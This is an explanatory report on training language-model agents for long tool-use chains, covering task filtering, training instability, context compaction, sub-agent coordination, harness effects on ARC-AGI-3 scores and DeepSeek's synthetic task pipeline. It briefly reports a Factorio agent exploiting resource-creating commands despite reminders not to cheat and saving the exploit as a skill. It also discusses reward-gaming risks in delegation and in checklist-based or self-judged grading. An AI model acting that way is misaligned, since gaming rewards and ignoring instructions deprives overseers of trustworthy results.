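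One solution is to choose tasks that the model can already solve occasionally. For its search training, Agents-A1 ran the fine-tuned model five times on each question and kept about 2,000 questions that produced both right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning then used eight attempts per question, with up to 300 calls in each. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 94% chance of passing this filter, but one it answers correctly 1% of the time has only a 5% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the hardest questions, and a developer who wants to use them later has to run the filter again with a better model.

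Another option is to mix easy and hard tasks. Wu and colleagues trained copies of their 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tasks each, varying only the difficulty. An easy task might set only a budget limit, while a hard one adds requirements for transport, meals and accommodation. The copy trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks succeeded on 49.9% of the test, compared with 45.3% for the copy trained only on easy tasks, 41.1% for medium and 25.9% for hard.

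Training on only the hard tasks still more than doubled the score from 12.2% after supervised fine-tuning, so Wu and colleagues' description of the result as a catastrophic collapse seems too strong. But the model had clearly missed some basics, since only 48.4% of its plans passed all the commonsense checks, compared with 83.0% with the mixture. The easy tasks seem to have given the model enough successes to learn these basics, which it then needed for the hard ones.

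A developer can also start with short attempts and lengthen them gradually. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this by raising the limit on steps per attempt in stages. The tasks stayed the same, but under a low limit the model could only finish the easier ones, and had to do so efficiently. As the limit rose, the model had room to explore and recover from mistakes.

On search tasks, a model trained with a cap of 10 steps from the start improved faster at first, then collapsed. With a cap of 5, training was stable but stopped improving. Raising the cap in stages avoided both problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 38.25% on the search test, compared with 34.0% for ordinary training in the same framework. Ten steps is very few by current standards, so the experiment is mainly useful as an early demonstration that the step limit itself can destabilise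 training.

Some algorithms try to find more of the rare successes by exploring differently. ARPO, for example, starts extra branches where the model seems uncertain. In the TravelPlanner study, it raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1% to 37.5%. With 7 billion parameters, however, ARPO scored 58.3%, below plain GRPO's 62.8%, and took almost 50% more computing time. The larger model apparently found enough successes without the extra branches.

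### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In the simplest training setup, the model finishes a whole batch of attempts before the software updates it. If seven attempts take 10 minutes each, an eighth takes an hour, and each has an equal share of the hardware, the hardware is idle for an average of 73% of the time.

Long chains make this worse because their lengths vary widely. The 9-billion-parameter search agent trained in *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) averaged 55 calls per question in testing, but one attempt in 20 took about 97 calls or more. Web pages also load at different speeds, and some never load.

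A time limit on each attempt shortens the wait, but it also cuts off the longest attempts, which developers need to train a model for long tasks. If the software scores all unfinished attempts as failures, the model may learn to avoid long attempts. Wu and colleagues excluded attempts that grew too long from the update but still counted their scores in the group average.

Asynchronous training avoids most of the wait by having some processors generate attempts continuously while others update the model with whatever attempts have finished. An early example was ASearcher, a search agent from 2025 whose chains passed 100 calls. Dou and colleagues used a milder version in which attempts and their tool calls progress independently, each with a time limit. The larger model rates the steps of finished attempts while others are still running.

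The disadvantage of fully asynchronous training is that the model changes while attempts are under way. A long attempt may span several updates, so the model is trained on choices it might no longer make. The limit on the probability ratio can also exclude parts of a successful attempt before the model has learned from it, because other updates have already pushed the ratios for those tokens past the limit.

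Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of old attempts without using asynchronous training. They increased the batch size from 32 to 512 questions while using 16 questions for each update, so the number of updates per batch rose from 2 to 32. In the largest batches, the last update used attempts from a model that was 31 updates out of date.

Qwen3-8B generally got worse as the batches grew, but Qwen2.5-7B showed no consistent decline. The two models also used different formats for tool calls, so it's hard to say why one was more sensitive. Still, developers can't assume that faster training has no drawback. If the model learns less from old attempts, some of the time saved goes into generating additional attempts.

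### Broken tools, malformed calls and collapse

Tools sometimes fail during training, and the model may be penalised for a failure it did not cause. Wu and colleagues made tools return error messages at random while training the 3-billion-parameter model, then tested it with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% per call made little difference. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final success rate was clearly lower.

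These thresholds may not apply to longer chains. The trajectories used for supervised fine-tuning in that study averaged about nine calls. At that length, if 5% of calls fail, 37% of attempts include at least one failure. With 200 calls, almost every attempt would include one, and even a 0.5% failure rate would affect 63% of attempts. A model that has learned to retry may cope with this easily, but an experiment with about nine calls per attempt is not enough to establish that.

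Environments can also be broken without producing an error message. Zhao and colleagues found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. For 866 of them, the model's group of attempts included both right and wrong answers, so training reinforced whatever searches happened to precede a right one.

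Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the difference between training algorithms. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions, the gap between the two copies of Wikipedia almost disappeared, which is good evidence that these questions had caused it. So checking that every task can be solved with the tools provided seems at least as valuable as choosing a better algorithm.

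Malformed calls are easier to detect, because the harness can't execute them. Nong and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward if an attempt contained an invalid call, and 0.2 if the model failed to mark the end of its reasoning. The share of failed tool calls fell from 12.8% before training to 2.0% afterwards. In a 55-call attempt, that means about one failed call instead of seven. The penalties were only one part of the training, so they may not account for the whole improvement.

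A familiar tool-call format also helps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the outcome reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.5% with the format it already knew and 42.4% with one described in its instructions. An untuned base model could not reliably produce the first format, and its training failed completely.

The most serious form of instability is collapse, in which the model gets worse as training continues. In one example, Nong and colleagues trained one copy of their model with room for 128,000 tokens per attempt and another with 64,000. The smaller limit cut off many attempts before the model had answered, so it received no reward for them. The model then shifted to short, incomplete attempts with few tool calls.

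The reward of the model with the smaller limit fell to nearly zero, and so did its entropy, a measure of how much its choices vary. Low entropy makes recovery difficult because GRPO-style methods learn by comparing the scores of different attempts, and nearly identical attempts tend to get the same score. In testing, this model gave a valid answer 67.0% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the model with the larger limit. It scored 22.8% on the search benchmark XBench, compared with 51.1% for the original model, though having less room during the test may also have contributed. With the larger limit, the reward still stayed flat unless the harness also removed old tool results from the context window.

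Zhao and colleagues found that allowing longer attempts can also lower scores. They trained and tested Qwen3-8B with limits of 4 to 32 searches, using four methods. With three of them, the model scored about 5 points lower at 32 searches than at 4. With the fourth, Tree-GRPO, it scored around 44% whatever the limit. Giving a trained model more searches in testing than it had in training never added more than 0.3 points.

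Almost all of the questions can be solved within 8 searches, so a limit of 32 offered little benefit and plenty of opportunity for training to go wrong. Even with that limit, the models averaged only 4 to 8 searches. The experiment shows that a higher limit doesn't teach a model to use it well, at least when the tasks don't require long searches, but it doesn't show that long chains are counterproductive.

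Repeating training questions also seems to encourage collapse. When Zhao and colleagues trained on 9,000 questions five times or 15,000 questions three times, at least one method collapsed. Training on 45,000 questions once, about the same total amount of training, went more smoothly for two of the methods, but the best checkpoints scored similarly in all three cases. Most runs peaked in the first half of training, so saving checkpoints and choosing the best one would have avoided much of the damage.

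Developers can also use the reward to lengthen or shorten chains. In LexiHorizon, each tool call raises the score for a correct or partly correct answer by 0.5%, up to 15% at 30 calls. The Agents-A1 team instead lets its model search without penalty for a set number of rounds, then applies a penalty that grows with each extra round. A model can therefore produce longer chains because it was rewarded differently, even if it is no more capable.

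### How far are these experiments from frontier training?

They are a long way from it, in both model size and chain length.

| Study | Parameters | Length of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Caps of 5 and 10 steps in the search comparison |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | About 1 to 3 searches, or 4 to 8 with a limit of 32 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | About 9 calls in the fine-tuning examples |
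| Nong and colleagues | 9 billion | 55 calls on average |
| Dou and colleagues | 4 billion | 80 steps on average |
| Agents-A1 team | 35 billion | Up to 300 calls in search training |

Kimi K2.6, one of the Agents-A1 team's comparison models, has about a trillion parameters, more than 140 times as many as the largest model in the TravelPlanner study. Frontier developers report chains of hundreds or thousands of calls. The two most systematic studies, by Wu et al. and Zhao et al., use some of the shortest attempts, presumably because each comparison requires dozens of training runs and long attempts take a lot of compute.

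These conclusions could easily change with model size. In the TravelPlanner study, the best reward changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the exploration methods went from an advantage to a disadvantage, so Wu and colleagues leave open how much larger models would behave. Rare successes and slow attempts make training harder at any size, but a stronger model succeeds more often on a given task, so its developer may not run into these problems until the tasks are much longer.

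## How can a chain run longer than the model's context window?

The harness has to remove or condense earlier material as the chain grows, so the model sees only part of what has happened so far. *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) describes an open research agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on one task with a context window of 256K (262,144) tokens. If the window had to hold all 600 calls, each would have an average of 437 tokens for the model's reasoning, its request and the result. A single web page can easily take 2,000 tokens. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi family of models, reports a coding task with more than 4,000 calls. A window of the same size would leave about 66 tokens for each.

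A larger window only delays the point at which a chain fills it. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the code repository of the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists a window of one million tokens for GLM-5.2. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step and the tool returns 2,000, the window is full after about 435 steps.

### Dropping old tool results

Tool results are the obvious thing to drop because they take up the most space and the model can often fetch them again. MiroThinker's harness keeps all the model's reasoning and calls but only the latest results. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) sets the limit at five results, so the harness removes the first when the sixth arrives.

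Suppose the window holds $W$ tokens, the model writes $a$ tokens per step, each result takes $r$ tokens and the harness keeps the last $K$ results. The maximum number of steps is then roughly

$$\frac{W}{a+r} \text{ if it keeps everything, and } \frac{W-Kr}{a} \text{ if it keeps only the last } K \text{ results.}$$

If each step adds 300 tokens of the model's own writing and a 2,000-token result, the limit with MiroThinker's window rises from about 114 steps to 840. At that point, the model's own writing has filled the window.

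The harness also shortens results before the model sees them. A smaller model reads each web page and passes on only the parts relevant to the request. The harness cuts off program output at a maximum length and marks the cut, so the model can ask for narrower output.

The model loses any detail it read but did not write down. If it opens a table of monthly figures at step 3 and notes only the July value, it must fetch the table again to get the August value at step 20. The MiroMind Team argues that the model's next action depends mostly on recent results, and reports a negligible loss of performance. This is plausible for web research, where the page is usually still available, but less obvious for tasks in which an old result can't be reproduced, such as the output of a program that the model has since changed.

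Once the context passes a threshold, Kimi's developers keep only the most recent round of tool messages, so short tasks lose nothing. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, they use a harsher method, also used for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its name, "discard-all", suggests that it clears the entire earlier tool history. On another search benchmark, DeepSearchQA, they used no context management and counted every task that exceeded the window as a failure. Kimi K2.6 still got 83.0% right, so many demanding searches fit into one window.

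MiroThinker-1.7 can also start over if it reaches its step cap without a valid answer. The harness deletes the whole attempt and gives the model the original question again. The model has to answer on the last permitted attempt, and if it doesn't, the harness uses the best intermediate answer it can find.

A restart frees the model from a mistaken line of reasoning, but it also deletes the record of which searches failed, so the model may repeat them. Some of the benefit comes from having more tries. If an attempt has a 30% chance of finding the answer and otherwise ends without one, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of finding it. Restarts don't correct confident wrong answers, because any valid answer ends the process.

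### Summarising and continuing

A model can keep working past its context limit by replacing its history with a summary, which can preserve information from the whole attempt in much less space. OpenAI calls this compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) presents that coding model as the company's first to be trained to work across several context windows. When a session approaches the limit, the model compacts its history and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. OpenAI claims that the model has worked for more than 24 hours on some internal tasks. The company does not explain how training rewarded good summaries. It also ran all its published evaluations of the model with compaction on, so the scores can't show how much compaction contributed.

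Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, gives more detail about its own model, Composer. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Composer works on the task until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. Composer reasons about what to keep, then writes the summary.
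4. Composer continues from the summary and a few other records, such as its plan and the remaining tasks.

The same cycle runs during reinforcement learning, and the final reward applies to every token Composer wrote, including the summaries. If an attempt with an advantage of +1.73 has three stretches of work joined by two summaries, all five pieces get +1.73. Summaries that leave out something important should turn up more often in failed attempts, so training should make them less likely. This method has the same weakness as any other shared reward, but it lets Cursor train on attempts much longer than the context window, because each piece fits into the window separately.

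Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written summarisation prompt thousands of tokens long, which produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long. They tested both methods on difficult software tasks, with summaries triggered at 40,000 and at 80,000 tokens, and report that the trained method halved the error caused by compaction. They don't define this error. If it means the points lost by not keeping the full context, a model that would score 60% with the full context and 50% with the prompted summaries would score 55% with its own summaries. The benchmark is also Cursor's own, so outsiders can't check the result.

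In one example, an early version of Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It took 170 steps and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000. The published summary lists what the model had built, the errors it had fixed, an unexplained crash and what to try next. It also notes that the simulator numbers its system calls differently from real hardware, so programs compiled in the usual way would not work. Without that note, the model would probably have had to rediscover the problem.

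Information losses can accumulate when a model summarises repeatedly, because each summary builds on the previous one. If a fact had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

A harness can make these losses reversible by saving the full history outside the context window. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness from the company Prime Intellect. The model has a Python session that stays open throughout the task, and it can write code to search its own history, including material that earlier summaries left out. It can also save notes and reusable procedures for later.

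What an agent saves isn't always good, though. In the factory-building game Factorio, an agent in this harness found commands that created resources directly inside its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill.

### Dividing the work among sub-agents

A coordinating model can also give parts of the task to sub-agents, each with its own context window. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one coordinator plans the task, creates sub-agents as it goes, runs them in parallel and combines their results. The sub-agents can have different roles, tools and underlying models.

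If a user asks for the finance chiefs of 100 companies and each search takes 40,000 tokens, a single model would need a context window of 4 million tokens to keep everything. If each company instead goes to a separate sub-agent that returns a 200-token answer, the coordinator reads only 20,000 tokens of answers.

But the coordinator doesn't see the evidence behind each answer, and the sub-agents may not see each other's discoveries. If one finds out that two of the companies have merged, another may still search for a company that no longer exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss of context between subtasks as a typical failure of coordinators, along with splitting a task too finely. It recommends a single agent for simple tasks in which each step follows from the last. Prime Agent reduces the isolation by letting sub-agents message the coordinator and each other.

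Models don't necessarily delegate well without training. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-source system in which a manager model hands searches to a second agent. The manager often stopped too early because it failed to use the search agent over several rounds, and in 10% of runs the system used no tools. Karten and colleagues similarly think that models underuse many of their harness's features because nobody trained them to use those features.

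Moonshot used a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning to train Kimi K2.5 to coordinate sub-agents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), creating a sub-agent is one of the coordinator's actions, so training can reinforce it like any other tool call. The survey found no other industrial developer that had explicitly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train a coordinator, but according to the survey, Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

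Rewarding delegation is risky because a coordinator could create sub-agents that contribute nothing. Moonshot therefore counts "critical steps", the steps on the longest path through the work. If a coordinator takes 5 steps and three sub-agents working in parallel take 10, 20 and 40, the total is 75 steps but the longest path is only 45. If one sub-agent does all 70 steps while the other two sit idle, the longest path is 75, so the coordinator gets no credit for creating the idle ones.

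Kimi's developers report that the swarm raised K2.5's BrowseComp score from 74.9% to 78.4% and K2.6's from 83.2% to 86.3%. K2.6's single-agent score already includes discard-all, so its gain of about three points comes on top of context management. The comparison doesn't hold the amount of computation constant, and the swarm may simply have searched more. (The largest swarms that Moonshot describes have hundreds of sub-agents and thousands of steps.)

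Sub-agents can also work in sequence. In a seven-day Factorio run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the coordinator in Prime Agent created 633 sub-agents in 149 waves, but no more than seven worked at once. The system produced 23.4 million tokens, far more than any context window could hold, and completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies.

### How much does context management help?

Context management raises BrowseComp scores substantially. In figures that SemiAnalysis, an AI and semiconductor research firm, attributes to Z.ai, GLM-5.1 rises from 68.0% to 79.3% with context management, and GLM-5 from 62.0% to 75.9%. AlphaNeural's *GLM 5* has a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5 results, which show gains of 13.9 to 30.8 points across six models.

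According to another copy of the model's documentation, FriendliAI's *GLM 5*, the baseline runs "without" context management still retained details from only the most recent five steps. By most definitions, that is context management too, and it resembles MiroThinker's method. GLM-5's 13.9-point gain is therefore the difference between two ways of managing the context, and a harness that kept everything until it ran out of space might have done worse than either. Context management also allows more searching, so the gain doesn't come only from a tidier context.

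Yen and colleagues give a better picture of why designs fail. They ran several on 300 BrowseComp questions:

- ReAct, in this version, added the full text of ten web pages to the context after every search. It mostly failed by running out of space.
- Search-o1 summarised the pages before adding them. It had enough space, but it fetched and summarised every page, including the irrelevant ones, and mostly failed by reaching its limit on calls.
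- Their own design, SLIM, returns only titles, addresses and short extracts from a search. The model then chooses which pages to open and gets the most relevant section of each. After a fixed number of steps, the model replaces its entire history with a summary.

With o3, SLIM answered 56% of the questions, eight percentage points more than the best open-source alternative at a similar cost. Results with two open-weight models show that the design matters a lot.

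| Model and design | Searches and page fetches per question | Cost per question (US cents) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash, ReAct | 27.8 | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, Search-o1 | 155.3 | 15.9 | 7.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, SLIM | 51.8 | 4.9 | 17.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ReAct | 26.1 | 3.2 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Search-o1 | 45.7 | 4.4 | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SLIM | 70.5 | 12.5 | 20.0% |

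With GLM-4.7 Flash, SLIM performed better than Search-o1 and cost less. With GPT-OSS-120B, it also performed better but cost almost three times as much, so extra searching could explain part of that gain. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, which its developers had already trained for research with reinforcement learning, scored 19.7% on BrowseComp with SLIM and 14.3% with Search-o1. The two designs were about equal on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

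Yen and colleagues say that SLIM needs far fewer tool calls, but they count every page fetch as a call. In Search-o1, one request from the model can trigger a search and ten fetches. At that rate, Search-o1's 155 operations in the table would come from only about 14 requests, compared with about 52 for SLIM. So although SLIM performs fewer operations, its chain is probably longer when measured by the model's requests.

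### The same model in a different harness

The most dramatic claim about a harness concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with humans. Karten and colleagues state that Prime Agent raises the score from 30% to 95.5%, and they identify the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's launch post, *Prime Agent: A self-improving RLM agent* (2026). The lower figure matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, verified in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

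But the 95.5% is for the public set of games, while ARC Prize's verified score is for a semi-private set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* counts 25 public environments and 55 semi-private ones, and notes that ARC Prize doesn't consider public scores a valid measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to those games. Agentpedia, a site with guides to coding agents, reports that 95.5% was the best run and that the median run was 95.24%, so picking the best one made little difference.

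The settings differ too. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "high" effort level, and its standard harness doesn't let the model run code. Karten and colleagues ran models in other harnesses, but the results fell below the published scores, so they compared against the published scores instead. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

Two other comparisons kept the model and the games the same. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of dropping old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth of the output tokens.

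According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores avoid settings specific to one provider to keep the comparison fair. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set in two harnesses. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in one with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

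| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | Same games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Yes, public |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | Yes, semi-private |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% | Yes, semi-private |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 95.5% | No |

The rows for Astra are the strongest evidence, because ARC Prize ran both tests itself. The gain is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Neither comparison separates the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, so the gains can't all be credited to better summaries.

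These results fit well with MiroThinker's. MiroThinker drops old tool results but keeps all the reasoning, apparently with little harm to performance. The ARC-AGI-3 harness kept a record of past moves but deleted the reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every action. The model's own conclusions may be the most important thing to keep, at least when the model can't look them up.

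Changing the harness often has a much smaller effect. Karten and colleagues compared Opus 5 in Prime Agent and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, on nine long tests. On seven, the scores were within two percentage points of each other, but on a test of long reasoning, Prime Agent led by 72.2% to 55.8%. When they had three other models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the choice of harness had little effect on the final records compared with random variation. Harnesses that preserve the information a model needs can give similar results, but deleting that information can make a capable model look weak.

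Chain length therefore depends on both the model and the harness, as Lambert argues benchmark scores do. In the arithmetic example above, the same model could take about 114 steps in one harness and 840 in another. Training makes the effects of the two harder to separate. Composer, for example, learned to write summaries in Cursor's harness and may not do as well in one that manages context differently.

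## What have developers disclosed about how frontier models are trained for this?

Developers of open-weight models have published a good deal about the tasks, scoring and algorithms they use to train models on tool calls, while OpenAI has only outlined its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives one of the clearest accounts in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which reports the number of tasks of each type, explains how the company made them and prints one in full.

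### Where DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks came from

DeepSeek trained V3.2 to use tools on four types of task.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Tools | Source of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Problems solved with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic | Written by models |

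Search questions make up 59% of DeepSeek's 85,267 training tasks. Even for tasks that used real tools, DeepSeek did not take the requests from its users' conversations.

DeepSeek builds each search question from an obscure subject found on the web. One agent researches the subject and writes a question with an answer. Several other agents then try to answer the question, and a verification agent checks all the answers. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is correct and all the others are wrong.

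This produces hard questions, but it also favours questions whose original answer is wrong, because other agents will rarely give the same wrong answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong original answer, and the other agents all fail on 95 of the 950 with correct answers. If the verification agent catches 40 of the 50 wrong answers, 10 of the remaining 105 questions have a wrong answer, which is almost 10%, about twice the original 5%. DeepSeek gives no error rate for its verification agent, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

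The software tasks are easier to verify. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it, and filtered them heavily. An agent running V3.2 then installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none of the others. The same tests can score the model's own fix.

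### One task from its creation to its score

An agent built everything for the general tasks, including the tools. DeepSeek gives enough detail to follow the process for its printed example, a three-day trip starting in Hangzhou.

1. DeepSeek gives the agent a category, such as travel planning, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. The agent collects data on cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions and stores it in a database.
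2. The agent writes the tools. The trip example has 15, including one that lists a city's hotels, one that gives details of a restaurant and one that submits the final itinerary.
3. It writes a simple task and two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function may use only the tools and ordinary calculations, so it can't read the answer straight from the database. If its solution fails the check, the agent revises either function until it passes.
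4. The agent makes the task harder in stages, updating both functions and adding tools if necessary.
5. DeepSeek has V3.2 attempt the tasks and discards any that it never solves in 100 attempts.

This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. The 100-attempt filter is more likely to keep hard tasks than the five-attempt filter used for Agents-A1, but it requires 20 times as many attempts. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept, compared with 5% under the five-attempt filter.

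In the finished task, the user wants no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction to appear twice. The second day has a budget that depends on the hotel:

- At 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost no more than 350 yuan together and both have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.
- At 500 to 800 yuan, one restaurant must have a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 180 yuan.
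- At 200 to 500 yuan, one restaurant must have a rating of at least 3.2.

Suppose the model chooses an 850-yuan hotel, a 100-yuan attraction and two restaurants that cost 340 yuan together, with ratings of 4.3 and 3.9. The costs are within budget, but the second restaurant's rating is too low, so the attempt fails. Another attempt with a 450-yuan hotel and the same restaurants passes.

If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, because V3.2's version of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. (DeepSeek also penalises length, which this calculation leaves out.)

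The check can be wrong, because the same agent writes the task, the solution and the check. In the example, a hotel that costs exactly 500 yuan falls into two price bands with different rules. The checking function applies only one band's rules, and the model has no way to determine which.

DeepSeek chose tasks like this because they are hard to solve and easy to check. With 10 cities and 10 hotels, restaurants and attractions in each, there would be about 500 trillion itineraries without repeats, and checking one takes only a few comparisons. The task is easier than that number suggests, because only the second day has a budget and choosing a cheap hotel removes most of the conditions.

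A sensible solution might take only 13 calls: one to list the cities, nine to list the hotels, restaurants and attractions in three of them, two to check a hotel's price and a restaurant's rating, and one to submit. So the best-documented training task seems to teach a model to plan with unfamiliar tools, but it takes far fewer calls than the hundreds or thousands in developers' showcase runs. Some of DeepSeek's other tasks, particularly the software ones, may well take much longer.

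### A smaller recipe that others can inspect

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) automated a similar process in *EnvScaler* and published their code. They built 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios, or about 37 scenarios per environment, compared with 2.4 for DeepSeek.

A language model inferred the environments from existing collections of instructions. A request to reschedule a flight, for example, implies a booking system with passengers, flights and rules. The model then planned what each environment should store and wrote it as a Python program. The average environment has about 19 tools.

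Two more models tested each environment. One sent it 100 calls, some deliberately invalid, such as a request to delete a file that didn't exist. The other read the tool's source code and judged whether the tool had behaved correctly. Song and colleagues discarded environments that passed fewer than 85% of these tests.

That threshold is rather low for multi-step tasks. If a tool misbehaves on 15% of calls, an attempt with 14 calls has a 90% chance of at least one error. This is closer to a worst case, because many of the environments probably did better than that threshold and the testing model may have chosen stranger calls than an agent would.

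The reward depends on the state of the environment when the attempt ends. A model breaks each task into a checklist and writes a function to check each item. If the task is to cancel an order, issue a refund and notify the customer, an agent that does the first two but not the third scores 0.67. The agent can complete the items in any order, which is an advantage over methods that compare its calls with a reference sequence. However, the checks only cover what is on the list, so an agent that also cancelled another customer's order could still get a full score.

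DeepSeek's process gives better evidence that each task is solvable, since it requires a working solution and at least one successful attempt. Song and colleagues derive each task from the environment's starting data but don't require a reference solution. They do show that the scores distinguish between models. In a sample of 50 scenarios, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 57.8 out of 100, compared with 37.5 for a 4-billion-parameter version that did no reasoning. Taking the best of eight attempts raised the larger model's score to 69.4, so its attempts differ enough in score for reinforcement learning to learn from the differences.

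They used 140 environments for supervised fine-tuning and 51 for reinforcement learning with the Reinforce++ algorithm, and they report large improvements on three tool-use benchmarks. The larger model averaged about 14 steps per attempt, or 26 when it had to get the details from a simulated user.

### Training specialists and combining them

To build V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software work and search. It then trained a single model to imitate examples the specialists generated. DeepSeek found that this model was slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields, but that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

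This last stage mixed reasoning, tool use and general helpfulness, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Rules scored the reasoning and tool tasks, while a judge model scored the general tasks using a separate rubric for each request. DeepSeek reports training for thousands of steps. The software left out the outdated attempts described earlier if the model had changed too much since producing them, but only if they scored below average.

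In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still trains specialists with GRPO but replaces the mixed stage with on-policy distillation. The final model makes its own attempts, and a specialist in the relevant field provides the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the specialist's weight and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are.

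For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 each to searching again and answering, while the search specialist assigns 0.9 and 0.1. If training moves the model's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the difference falls from 0.51 to 0.04. More than ten specialists served as teachers.

This reduces the problem of shared credit in long attempts, because the model gets separate feedback on every token instead of waiting for a final score. But the specialists were still trained with GRPO, so the problem remains when the ability first develops.

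A group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence chose a different method for its largest open model, which has 375 billion parameters. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, one each for search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions or declining to answer. It then merged their parameters into one model in a few minutes. The merged model still struggled with some things, such as unfamiliar harness formats, so the team finished with supervised fine-tuning.

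The two developers disagree about how well merging works. The K2-Horizon team reports that it kept most of each specialist's gains, while DeepSeek presents distillation as a way to avoid the losses that merging often causes. Neither reports a comparison of the two methods on the same specialists. Both claims could be true if the losses from merging are small enough for a final round of fine-tuning to repair.

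K2-Horizon is the most open of these projects. Its developers released the weights, training logs, checkpoints, reinforcement learning software and the code that generates the training tasks. They also report that extensive training on long tasks made smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops. For the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, they had to add another stage of training on examples of that behaviour.

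### The model as its own judge

DeepSeek also changed how it scores attempts at tasks that have no simple check. V4 itself grades the attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its other abilities. DeepSeek claims that this gives very robust scores and needs few human judgements.

The obvious risk is that the model and its judge share the same mistakes. If V4 has learned something false, it may write it in a report and then mark the report as accurate. DeepSeek's description of the method does not report checking for this. The risk should be smaller for software tasks, where tests can show whether the code works.

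DeepSeek also trained versions of V4 to reason for different lengths of time, giving each its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence from a very large model that developers set how long a model works partly through the reward.

### Keeping long attempts running

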